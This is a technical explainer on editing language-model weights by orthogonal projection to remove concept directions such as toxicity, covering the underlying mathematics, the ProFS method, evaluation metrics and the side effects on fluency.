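# Removing learned concept directions from model weights by orthogonal projection: how it works, what it preserves and where fluency suffers

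## Where a language model's weights hold a concept

A language model predicts the next word of a text, and its weights are the numbers, often billions, that it learns in training. From web text, a model learns grammar and facts but also insults and stereotypes, which developers usually suppress with further training. Projection is an alternative that takes less computation. Researchers compare the model's internal vectors on, say, toxic and harmless sentences, find the direction along which the two groups differ, and alter some of the weight matrices so that they can no longer produce anything along that direction. They do this with an orthogonal projection, which deletes a vector's component along the chosen direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to establish whether a concept such as toxicity has its own direction, which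 depends on how a model works inside.

### The residual stream and the feed-forward block

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector of *d* numbers. In GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019 used in much of the early work on weight projection, *d* is 1,024. Each vector passes through a stack of layers (24 in GPT-2 medium), and each layer adds its output to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the sum, *x*, with each vector in a table of output embeddings, which has one vector $e_t$ for every token *t* in the vocabulary. The larger $e_t \cdot x$ is, the more likely the model is to produce *t* next.

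Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token's vector to another's. The feed-forward block then works on each vector separately, and it is the larger part: Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, put its share at two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. The block expands the vector to *m* hidden units (usually four times *d*), applies a nonlinear function *f*, and maps the result back to width *d* through its output matrix *W*, which has *d* rows and *m* columns. Leaving out constant terms,

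$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W a = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i w_i, \qquad a_i = f(k_i \cdot x).$$

Here $k_i$ is the "key" of hidden unit *i*, a vector that determines which inputs activate the unit, and $w_i$, the *i*-th column of *W*, is the unit's value vector. The value vectors stay fixed after training and only the coefficients $a_i$ change from token to token, so the block always adds a weighted sum of the same *m* vectors to the residual stream. Newer models such as Qwen3 use an extra matrix to compute the coefficients, but their output is still a weighted sum of the columns of the last matrix.

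Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by sampling 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Keys in the lower nine layers generally responded to surface wording, while those in the upper layers responded to topics.

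The value vectors gave a weaker signal. In the upper layers, the token that a value vector favoured most matched the token that followed the passage most strongly activating its key in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. In the same experiments, a typical token activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the block's combined output favoured a token that none of its value vectors favoured individually. Deleting one value vector is therefore unlikely to remove a concept, which is a reason to look for directions that many value vectors share.

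### Reading a direction through the vocabulary

A vector of 1,024 numbers means nothing to a human reader, but the output embeddings offer a way to translate it. Suppose a block adds $a w$ to the residual stream. The score of token *t* rises by $a\,(e_t \cdot w)$, so, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the probability of *t* grows by the factor

$$\exp\big(a\,(e_t \cdot w)\big).$$

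*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) splits this effect into a static score $e_t \cdot w$, which depends only on the weights, and the coefficient *a*, which depends on the input. Ranking the vocabulary by static score shows which words the vector promotes. For one value vector in GPT-2, the top-ranked words were "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers", and for another they were relative pronouns.

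People see patterns even in random lists, so the study included a control. Annotators matched 37% of the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors to some concept, against 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. For the Wikipedia model, the shares were 55% and 23%. Well over half of GPT-2's top tokens still fitted no concept that the annotators could name. In another test, increasing the weight of only ten value vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared these vectors with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activity into readable pieces, and found the vectors almost as easy to interpret.

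One problem with this method is that a value vector's effect depends on the sign of its coefficient. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, read value vectors from a small Qwen3 model and found that some with harmless top tokens, such as "heed" and "stable", promoted swear words when their coefficient was negative. A label like "toxic vector" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the sign. The vector lies on the same line under either sign, and a projection removes the whole line.

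Early layers are also easy to misread. The 2020 experiments found almost no match between keys and values in the lower ten layers, possibly because early layers use different coordinates from the output embeddings. The 2022 study found recognisable concepts at every depth, so the problem is less severe than it first looked. Still, a meaningless list from an early layer is weak evidence that the vector carries nothing.

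### The linear representation hypothesis

Any vector of width *d* can be translated this way, including one that appears nowhere in the weights. Reading off a "toxicity direction" makes sense only if the model represents toxicity as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models represent concepts as directions. Its best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman".

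Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, that networks represent every concept linearly, from a weak one, that they represent some concepts linearly. The strong version is false, since GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle and several models represent numbers on a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support, including experiments on sentiment and detoxification in GPT-2 XL, OPT and Llama 3 8B, but it is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be counted among the concepts that aren't represented linearly. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only when it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise describes the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but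 a family".

The choice of concept strongly affects how well a linear classifier can read it from a model's residual stream. In a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, a linear classifier could tell black discs from white ones only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The layer matters too. Across many concepts, the middle layers show the clearest directions, although the mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, and nobody has explained the mismatch.

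The survey's most important distinction for model editing is between a direction that researchers can read and a direction that the model uses. A classifier may separate toxic from harmless text along a direction that has no influence on which word comes next, so removing it would achieve nothing. Reading a direction through the output embeddings gives somewhat better evidence, because it measures a direct effect on word probabilities, but only an intervention shows whether the model uses the direction.

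*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a model can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if it represents them linearly and reads them out linearly. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually orthogonal directions. If a model stores more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and deleting one also removes a little of the concepts it overlaps with. The overlap can be slight, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, but the directions of related concepts may be much closer together.

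### Toxic directions in GPT-2

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) looked for toxicity in GPT-2 medium this way in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*. Their method, ProFS, takes the differences between the model's vectors for toxic texts and for matched harmless ones. It then finds candidate directions by singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into directions ranked by strength. With 500 samples, layer 14 gave the following results.

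| Vector | Some of its top tokens | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean vector | "and", "the", "in", punctuation | Stopwords and other frequent tokens |
| First singular vector | Strong swear words | Toxic |
| Second singular vector | "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid" | Toxic |
| Third singular vector | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement" | Topic |
| Fourth singular vector | "nation", "globalization", "continent", "empire" | Topic |

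Toxicity appears to occupy two directions, separate from the grammatical tokens in the mean vector and from subject matter. A second sample of 500 produced the same pattern. At layer 16, however, the third singular vector also looked toxic, with tokens such as "illegally" and "sexually", so the number of directions to remove varies with the layer. The labels are also a little loose. "Really" and "kinda" are casual words rather than toxic ones, so the second direction probably carries informality as well as abuse.

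### From word embeddings to weights

The idea of projecting a concept away predates large language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used a word2vec table that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers. They took the differences between ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among them. The occupations closest to "she" along this direction were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", while "maestro" and "skipper" were closest to "he". They then subtracted the gender component from every word that ought to be neutral, but not from words such as "queen" that are gendered by definition.

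That exemption was easy because a word table has a separate row for each word. A weight matrix has no row for "queen", and editing it affects every text the model processes, so it is much harder to remove the stereotype while keeping factual gender.

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, studied sentences instead of words and toxicity instead of gender. They masked the offensive words in toxic comments, compared the vectors that the language model BERT produced with and without the masks, and derived seven directions from the comparison. A classifier flagged 867 of 1,000 toxic Wikipedia comments before the removal and 14 afterwards. Directions learned from one collection of comments also worked on others, though less well in some combinations. The modified vectors had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 with the originals,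 which is a sizeable change for an edit meant to preserve meaning. The classifier was trained on unmodified vectors, so the drop shows only that the removal disrupted the features it relied on. A new classifier might have detected toxicity from other features. The experiments also didn't involve text generation, so they don't show how the removal would affect a model's writing.

A language model computes new vectors for every token, so removing the toxic direction from them during generation adds work at each step. Uppaal et al. and Duan et al. apply the projection to *W* instead. If no value vector has a component along the toxic direction, no weighted sum of value vectors can have one either, whatever the input. The edit is made once, and the edited model has the same architecture as the original, takes the same compute to run, and can be swapped in for it.

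ProFS also needs little data and runs quickly. Using 500 pairs of texts, it took 16 seconds on GPT-2 medium with a single graphics card. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, took 187 seconds on the same pairs. The two methods needed similar amounts of graphics memory at this scale.

### How researchers measure the result

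Toxicity scores in this field mostly come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity. Each sentence is cut in half, and the model has to continue the first half. Some of these prompts are toxic, and others are harmless openings that lead to toxic text. For 1,225 prompts, all five unmodified models in the study produced at least one highly toxic continuation. Work on projection uses a similar "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts and scores the continuations with Detoxify, an automatic classifier. GPT-2 medium scores 48% before any edit. Newer models without safety training do little better. Duan and colleagues scored the first ten tokens of each continuation and measured 0.45 for Qwen3-8B and 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale from 0 to 1.

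Gehman and colleagues warn that automatic toxicity classifiers rely heavily on swear words and overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. The reliance on swear words matters particularly here because the directions in the ProFS table largely represent swearing, so an edit that removed only the swear words and left the hostility could still score well.

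The second measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it did not write. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The usual test text is WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, on which unedited GPT-2 medium scores 29.7. Models divide text into tokens differently, so perplexity is most useful for comparing the same model before and after an edit. Some tables also use "perplexity" for a larger model's score on text that the edited model writes. That score is 18.5 for unedited GPT-2 medium and is not comparable with the 29.7.

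For larger models, researchers also measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Uppaal and colleagues average the scores from seven tests of reading, common sense and school science. Guessing would score about 36%, since some of the tests offer only two answers per question, and Mistral 7B scores 64% before editing. The software checks which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write anything. A model that has started to write incoherent sentences may therefore still rank the right answer highest.

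## The projection step by step

The edit subtracts the component along a direction *v* from every column of *W*, the output matrix of a feed-forward block. Its guarantees follow from linear algebra alone, so they hold for any matrix and any direction, whether or not the direction represents a concept.

### Removing one direction

Let *v* be a unit vector of width *d*. Each value vector $w_i$ has a component $v \cdot w_i$ along *v*. Subtracting that component leaves $w_i - (v \cdot w_i)\,v$, and doing this for all *m* columns at once gives

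$$W' = W - v\,(v^\top W) = (I - vv^\top)\,W,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The product $v^\top W$ is a row of *m* numbers, one per hidden unit, which measure how strongly each unit writes along *v*.

To derive the main guarantee, multiply the edited matrix by $v^\top$ from the left. Because *v* has length 1, $v^\top v = 1$ and

$$v^\top W' = v^\top W - (v^\top v)(v^\top W) = 0.$$

The block outputs $W'a$, where *a* is the vector of hidden activity, so the output's component along *v* is zero for every *a* and therefore for every prompt.

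If a direction *u* is at right angles to *v*, then $u \cdot v = 0$ and $u^\top W' = u^\top W - (u \cdot v)(v^\top W) = u^\top W$. Given the same input, the original and edited blocks have the same hidden activity, so they write the same amount along *u*.

*W'* is also the closest matrix to *W* that cannot write along *v*, if distance means the sum of squared differences between entries. Let *M* be any matrix with $v^\top M = 0$. The columns of $W - W'$ all point along *v*, and the columns of $W' - M$ are all at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras

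$$\|W - M\|_F^2 = \|W - W'\|_F^2 + \|W' - M\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The first term on the right doesn't depend on *M*, and the second is zero only if $M = W'$. The same argument applied to outputs shows that $W'a$ is the closest vector to $Wa$ with no component along *v*. This kind of distance counts every direction in the residual stream equally, though later layers may react much more to some directions than to others.

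A small example has a stream of width 3 and a block with two hidden units:

$$v = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first hidden unit writes 2.2 along *v* and the second writes 0.8. Subtracting *v* times this row from *W* gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1.32 & 0.48 \\ 1.76 & 0.64 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.32 & -0.48 \\ 0.24 & 0.36 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

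If both hidden units have activity 1, the output changes as follows.

| | Original block | Edited block |
|---|---|---|
| Output | (1, 3, 3) | (-0.8, 0.6, 3) |
| Component along *v* | 3 | 0 |
| Component along (0.8, -0.6, 0), at right angles to *v* | -1 | -1 |
| Component along (0, 0, 1), at right angles to *v* | 3 | 3 |

### Removing a subspace

For a concept that occupies several directions, collect *k* of them as the columns of a *d*-by-*k* matrix *V*. If the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then $V^\top V = I$, and the edit becomes

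$$W' = (I - P)\,W, \qquad P = VV^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top.$$

The three derivations above also hold with *V* in place of *v*. Uppaal and colleagues use this formula in ProFS, with *k* = 2 for GPT-2 and *k* = 10 for their larger models. Any set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace gives the same *P*, so a method only has to find the right subspace, not particular directions within it.

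The directions must be perpendicular. If a researcher extracts nearly the same toxic direction from two layers and adds the two outer products, the sum is close to $2vv^\top$. $I - 2vv^\top$ reverses the component along *v* instead of deleting it, so the 3 in the example would become -3. Deleting overlapping directions one after the other doesn't work either, because the second subtraction puts back a little of the first direction. Singular value decomposition avoids the problem by returning perpendicular directions. A researcher who combines directions from separate sources must first replace them with a perpendicular set that spans the same subspace.

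### What else the edit removes

Suppose that a related concept, such as informality, has a unit direction *r* whose cosine with *v* is *c*. A block that used to write *r* now writes $r - cv$, and the component of this vector along *r* is

$$r \cdot (r - cv) = 1 - c^2.$$

A concept with a cosine of 0.3 to the removed direction loses 9% of its component along its own direction, and one with a cosine of 0.5 loses 25%. At a cosine of 0.03, typical of two random directions in GPT-2 medium, the loss is only 0.09%. When the edit removes a subspace, the losses from its perpendicular directions add up, so a concept with a cosine of 0.2 to each of ten such directions loses 40%.

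This calculation assumes that the block writes only *r*. For an arbitrary output *y*, the component along *r* falls by $c\,(v \cdot y)$, which can exceed the component itself. In the worked example, the first coordinate axis has a cosine of 0.6 with *v* and the output has a component of 3 along *v*, so the first coordinate falls by 1.8, from 1 to -0.8. Removing *v* from a strongly toxic output can therefore change its component along a related concept's direction by far more than 9%.

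Real concepts can overlap much more than random directions do. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, took an instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared its vectors for the same text attributed to a reckless or a cautious speaker. The differences gave an eight-dimensional "persona" subspace, and similar comparisons gave subspaces for style and topic. The persona subspace's overlap, measured as an average squared cosine, was 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic. By the arithmetic above, deleting the persona subspace would remove about 18% of the squared length of an average direction in the style subspace, compared with an expected 0.16% for random subspaces of this size.

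If a matrix has no preferred direction, such as one filled with independent random numbers, each of the *d* perpendicular directions holds an equal share of its squared norm on average, so removing *k* of them removes *k*/*d* of the squared norm on average. In a model of width 4,096, that is 0.24% for 10 directions and 6.25% for 256. According to *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), the toxic subspace found by GLOSS, a method that removes the same subspace from every edited layer, covers less than 1% of the model's width and usually less than 0.5%.

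Trained matrices do have preferred directions, so the exact share must be computed as $\|V^\top W\|_F^2 / \|W\|_F^2$, which takes one multiplication. In the worked example it is 5.48 out of 15, or 37%, slightly more than the one-third expected for a random matrix. The share measures size rather than importance, but comparing it with *k*/*d* can be informative. Uppaal and colleagues found that much more of the first training update from DPO lay in their toxic subspace than would be the case for a random matrix, particularly in later layers. This suggests that DPO also acts on those directions. By contrast, Nadaf found that the persona component held only 0.3% of the squared norm of the weight changes that had made a Qwen model misaligned, no more than a random component of the same size. Subtracting the persona component did not reduce the misalignment.

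### What still writes along *v*

The zero in the derivation applies only to the edited block. The residual stream is a sum, so its component along *v* after the last layer is

$$v \cdot x_{\text{final}} = v \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\text{attention}} v \cdot y_j + \sum_{\text{feed-forward}} v \cdot y_j,$$

where $x_0$ is the token's initial embedding and $y_j$ is the output of block *j*. Editing a feed-forward block sets one term to zero. GPT-2 medium has 50 matrices that write to the stream: 24 in attention, 24 in feed-forward blocks, and the two tables that encode tokens and their positions. ProFS edits only the feed-forward matrices from layer 11 upwards, fewer than a third of the total.

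The projection removes a block's contribution along the concept direction whether it promotes the concept or suppresses it, so the edited model can end up with a larger component along that direction than the original. For example, if the residual stream enters a block with a component of 2 along a toxic direction and the block normally adds -1.5, the result is 0.5 in the original model and 2 in the edited one.

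Removing *v* from the stream throughout requires an edit to every matrix and bias that writes to it. Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024), in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, list the matrices as the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs, the token embeddings and, where a model has them, the position embeddings. Editing all of these gives the same model as deleting the subspace from the stream at run time, once after the embeddings and once after each attention or feed-forward block. To derive this, suppose that the stream *x* has no component in the subspace when it reaches a block *F*. Then $(I - P)x = x$, and deleting the subspace after the block gives

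$$(I - P)\big(x + F(x)\big) = x + (I - P)F(x).$$

A model with an edited output matrix and bias computes the right-hand side. The two versions start from the same projected embedding, so they agree after the first block and, by the same argument, after every later block.

Jiang, Gu and colleagues used a special case of this result in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023). Many transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before a block reads it. This is the same as projecting out the direction $(1, \ldots, 1)/\sqrt{d}$. They proved that the stream stays free of this direction if and only if the initial embedding and the output of every block are free of it, and they met this condition by editing the output weights and biases. The edited model gives exactly the same predictions, because no block could read the mean in the original, and it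 runs 1–10% faster with a simpler normalisation. Later blocks do read a concept direction worth removing, so removing it can change the model's predictions.

If some of these matrices remain unedited, the direction can come back. In a misaligned model, Nadaf projected a persona subspace out of matrices that write to the residual stream, then extracted the persona direction again. About 97% of the new direction lay inside the removed subspace. The edited matrices could no longer write to that subspace, so this component presumably came from unedited parts of the network.

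Deleting a direction completely does not guarantee that the behaviour disappears. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deleted one direction at all 80 layers of a model at run time, because later layers could write the direction back if it were deleted at only one. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 on one half of the test items and from 23 to 5 on the other. The remaining cases may depend on other directions. The researchers measured the direction at layer 40, so it is also possible that the concept lies along a different direction in other layers.

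### How later layers react

When only one block has been edited, the weight edit is exactly equivalent to projecting that block's output at run time. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this in two steps. The block computes its hidden activity *a* before *W* acts, so changing *W* does not change *a*, and $(I - P)(Wa) = ((I - P)W)a$. The block's output is therefore the same under either procedure, so all later parts of the network compute the same results.

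The inputs to later blocks still differ from those in the original model. Let $\delta = PWa$ be the vector that the edit removes from the stream. A later block that used to compute $F(x)$ now computes $F(x - \delta)$, so its output changes by approximately $-J\delta$, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *F* at *x*. This change can point in any direction, including at right angles to *v*. The exact preservation derived earlier therefore applies only to the first edited block's own output. If the edit covers several layers, the hidden activity in the second edited block already differs from the original.

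Normalisation alone is enough to change a block's input, even if the block doesn't use *v*. In most current models, each block rescales the stream to a standard size before reading it. If the deleted component made up 4% of the stream's squared length, this rescaling makes everything else about 2% larger.

Khemais derives a formula for this knock-on effect when an edit to an attention head changes the input of the feed-forward block in the same layer. The error of the linear approximation grows with the square of $\|\delta\|$ if the block's curvature is bounded. Khemais then tests 39 edits on small transformers trained on an artificial task. A simple prediction that ignored the knock-on effect tended to match the edited network less well when the effect was larger, with a rank correlation of -0.83.

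In GPT-2, edits to different layers seem to interact only mildly. When Uppaal and colleagues edited layers separately, the changes in token probabilities added up to nearly the same totals as when they edited the layers together. But small changes can still alter the text. In the 80-layer experiment, deleting a random direction as a control left the behaviour largely intact but changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one run and 44 of 50 in the other.

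### Models that normalise a block's output

The derivations so far assume that *W* is the last thing to act before the block's output joins the stream. This is true of GPT-2 and Llama 3, which normalise only a block's input. In *Peri-LN* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues describe a newer design that normalises the output as well:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \mathrm{Norm}\big(F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\big).$$

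Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) confirms that all three sizes of the model work this way in both attention and feed-forward blocks. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 as further examples.

Gemma 2 uses root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a vector *y* by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, $\gamma_j$. If all the scales were equal, normalisation would change only the vector's length, and an output orthogonal to *v* would stay orthogonal. Unequal scales also change the vector's direction. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) describes the normalised vectors as lying on an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the scales.

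In the worked example, let the scales be (1, 2, 1). The edited output (-0.8, 0.6, 3) has a root mean square of 1.83. Multiplying the output by the scales gives (-0.8, 1.2, 3), and dividing by 1.83 leaves a component along *v* of 0.48/1.83, or about 0.26. Without the edit, the component after normalisation would have been 2.15, so the projection still removes most of it, but not all. The projection also no longer preserves components at right angles to *v*. The third coordinate, which is one of these, rises from 1.19 to 1.64 because the edit shortens the vector and normalisation then enlarges what is left.

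The component of the normalised output along *v* is proportional to $\sum_j v_j \gamma_j y_j$, the dot product of *y* with the vector $\gamma \odot v$ (each entry of *v* times the corresponding scale). Projecting *W* away from $\gamma \odot v$, rescaled to unit length, instead of *v* therefore makes that component zero for every input, although the overall size still changes. The ProFS formula does not include this correction, which is unnecessary for the GPT-2, Mistral, OPT and GPT-J models that Uppaal and colleagues edited.

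Some recent models have several parallel residual streams and mix them between blocks. *cmHC* (2026) discusses this design, called hyper-connections, and names DeepSeek-V4 as a model that uses a version of it. If the mixing only forms weighted sums of whole vectors, it cannot create a component along *v* that none of the streams had. Complete deletion therefore still works if every stream starts with no component along *v* and every block is edited, but a direction found in one stream may not carry the same concept in another.

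### Biases, strength and storage order

Many blocks add a constant bias vector to their output. A bias behaves like an extra value vector $w_0$ whose coefficient is always 1, so it needs the same edit:

$$w_0' = (I - P)\,w_0.$$

If only *W* changes, the block's output bias still adds a fixed amount along *v* for every token. This amount carries no information about the prompt, but it can still raise or lower the probability of toxic words. The ProFS formula covers only the weights, so applying it to GPT-2, which has output biases, leaves this amount in place. Many newer models avoid the problem by omitting these biases. For instance, the module listing in Google's *Gemma explained* shows none in Gemma 2's attention projections.

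Gemma 2 uses the same embedding table to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, so projecting *v* out of the table changes both what enters the first layer and how the model computes output scores from the final vector.

A weaker version of the edit removes only part of the component:

$$W_b = (I - bP)\,W.$$

A partial edit of strength *b* multiplies each component in the subspace by $1 - b$ and leaves components at right angles alone. With *b* = 0.5, the 3 in the example becomes 1.5, and a related concept with cosine *c* keeps $1 - bc^2$ of its own component, compared with $1 - c^2$ under full projection. Anyone who knows the subspace and *b* can reverse a partial edit by dividing the components in the subspace by $1 - b$. Reversing a full projection requires the deleted row $v^\top W$, which has 4,096 numbers per direction and layer in GPT-2 medium.

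Values of *b* above 1 reverse the component. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) includes an extreme case, an edit to one attention head with *b* = 7, which multiplies the component by -6. The edit, intended for a test of instruction following, involves a single direction but changed 258,128 of the head's 262,144 output weights, because subtracting a multiple of *v* alters every row in which *v* has a non-zero entry.

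In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the projection at partial strength at run time, replacing the model's final vector *h* with $h - bPh$ before the output embeddings *E* turn it into word scores. They prove that the scores stay exactly the same for any *h* at right angles to the subspace, and argue that this makes the approach safer than editing *E*. It is safer in this respect than a freely trained change to *E*. But replacing *E* with $E(I - bP)$ gives exactly the same scores as the run-time method for every *h*, since $E(h - bPh) = \big(E(I - bP)\big)h$.

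Here the projector multiplies from the right because *E* reads from the stream. Multiplying a matrix by $I - P$ from the left stops it from writing to the subspace, and multiplying from the right stops it from reading from the subspace. Mixing up the two is an easy mistake because software stores matrices in different orders. PyTorch's standard linear layer stores the output matrix as *d*-by-*m*, like *W* here. The Hugging Face version of GPT-2 stores the transpose, with value vectors as rows, and Duan and colleagues write their formulas that way too. Since *P* is symmetric, transposing the edit gives

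$$(W')^\top = W^\top (I - P),$$

so the projector moves to the right-hand side. In a feed-forward block, putting it on the wrong side causes an error message, because *d* and *m* differ. Some models have square attention output matrices, and there the wrong multiplication runs without complaint and deletes a part of the attention output matrix's input instead. Checking that $V^\top W'$ is zero catches the mistake. The check needs a small tolerance, since rounding to the 16-bit format that many models use can change each entry by up to 0.4%.

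## ProFS: a separate toxic subspace for each layer

Projection removes whatever subspace it is given, so the hard part is finding one that contains the unwanted behaviour and little else. ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) looks for a toxic subspace in each layer separately. Uppaal and colleagues first released the method as DeTox in 2024 and presented it as ProFS at ICLR in 2025.

### From paired texts to an edited matrix

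ProFS needs pairs of texts that differ in toxicity and, ideally, in nothing else. The pairs come from a set of 24,576 that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) generated with GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. Both texts in a pair continue the same Wikipedia sentence. They produced the harmless text by always taking the model's most likely next token, and the toxic text with PPLM, a technique that shifts the model's internal vectors to raise a toxicity classifier's score.

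ProFS uses *N* = 500 of these pairs and repeats five steps in every layer from a starting layer $L_0$ to the last:

1. Run the model on each text and record the layer's vector at the last token. Stacked as rows, these vectors form two *N*-by-*d* matrices, $X_{\text{tox}}$ and $X_{\text{safe}}$.
2. Subtract one from the other: $T_0 = X_{\text{tox}} - X_{\text{safe}}$.
3. Average the rows of $X_{\text{safe}}$ to get the mean harmless vector $\mu$, and remove the component along it from every row: $T = T_0\,(I - \mu\mu^\top/\|\mu\|^2)$.
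4. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to *T* and make the top *k* right singular vectors the columns of *V*.
5. Replace the layer's output matrix *W* with $(I - VV^\top)W$.

The first right singular vector of *T* is the direction along which the squared components of the rows have the largest sum. Each later vector maximizes this sum among the directions orthogonal to all earlier ones.

In a small example, the stream has width 3, and its coordinates carry the topic, toxicity and common words, in that order. Two harmless texts have the vectors (1, 0, 4) and (-1, 0, 4), and their toxic partners have (1, 3, 5) and (-1, 2, 3). Subtracting each harmless vector from its toxic partner cancels the topic and gives (0, 3, 1) and (0, 2, -1). The mean harmless vector is (0, 0, 4), and removing its direction from the differences leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Their top singular vector is (0, 1,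 0), the toxicity axis.

Step 3 protects grammar, since the mean vector mostly promotes stopwords and punctuation. The columns of *V* are at right angles to $\mu$, so for the same input each edited block writes exactly as much along $\mu$ as before. Without this step, the edited GPT-2 writes nonsense. The usual centring in statistics would instead subtract the average row of $T_0$, which is the average difference between toxic and harmless text, and so would remove much of the signal.

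To choose *k*, Uppaal and colleagues first ran ScreeNot, a statistical procedure that estimates how many singular values to keep, on 50 pairs with an upper limit of 10. Most estimates were 2 or 3, and a few were 4 or 5. They then used cross-validation to choose *k* = 2 for GPT-2 medium and *k* = 10 for their larger models, twice the highest ScreeNot estimate.

The paper's main text and appendix give different values for the starting layer, $L_0$. The main text sets it to 11 for GPT-2 medium and GPT-J and to 15 for the other models, while the appendix lists edits to layers 15–24 in GPT-2, 10–28 in GPT-J and 20–32 in the rest. The appendix reports the main GPT-2 result next to layers 15–24, so that range is the one to try first when reproducing it.

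### Why subtracting pairs isolates toxicity

Uppaal and colleagues justify the procedure with a factor model, which treats each vector as a sum of a few hidden components. For pair *i*,

$$x_i^{\text{tox}} = a_i^{\text{tox}}\mu + Bf_i + Hh_i + u_i^{\text{tox}}, \qquad x_i^{\text{safe}} = a_i^{\text{safe}}\mu + Hh_i + u_i^{\text{safe}}.$$

The first term represents stopwords and other frequent tokens. The *k* columns of *B* are the toxic directions, and $f_i$ holds *k* numbers for how strongly the toxic text uses each of them. *H* and $h_i$ do the same for context, such as the subject of the text, and *u* is noise. The context term is the same in both equations, so subtraction cancels it. Removing the direction of $\mu$ cancels the first term too and leaves

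$$t_i = B^* f_i + n_i, \qquad B^* = \left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\|\mu\|^2}\right)B,$$

where $n_i$ is what remains of the noise. Stacking these rows gives $T = F(B^*)^\top + G$, a toxic signal plus a noise matrix. If *G* is zero and the pairs between them use all *k* toxic directions, the top *k* singular vectors span exactly the same subspace as $B^*$. Any part of toxicity that lies along $\mu$ is missing from $B^*$, so the edit leaves that part in place.

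The data only partly fit the assumption of a shared context, because the two texts in a pair start with the same words but soon diverge. In one published pair, the harmless text describes a trip to a family farm in Minnesota and the other reviews television episodes. In another, the harmless text is about netball associations investigating a scandal, while the supposedly toxic one is about them calling off a tournament and contains no abuse. Such pairs add topic differences to *T*.

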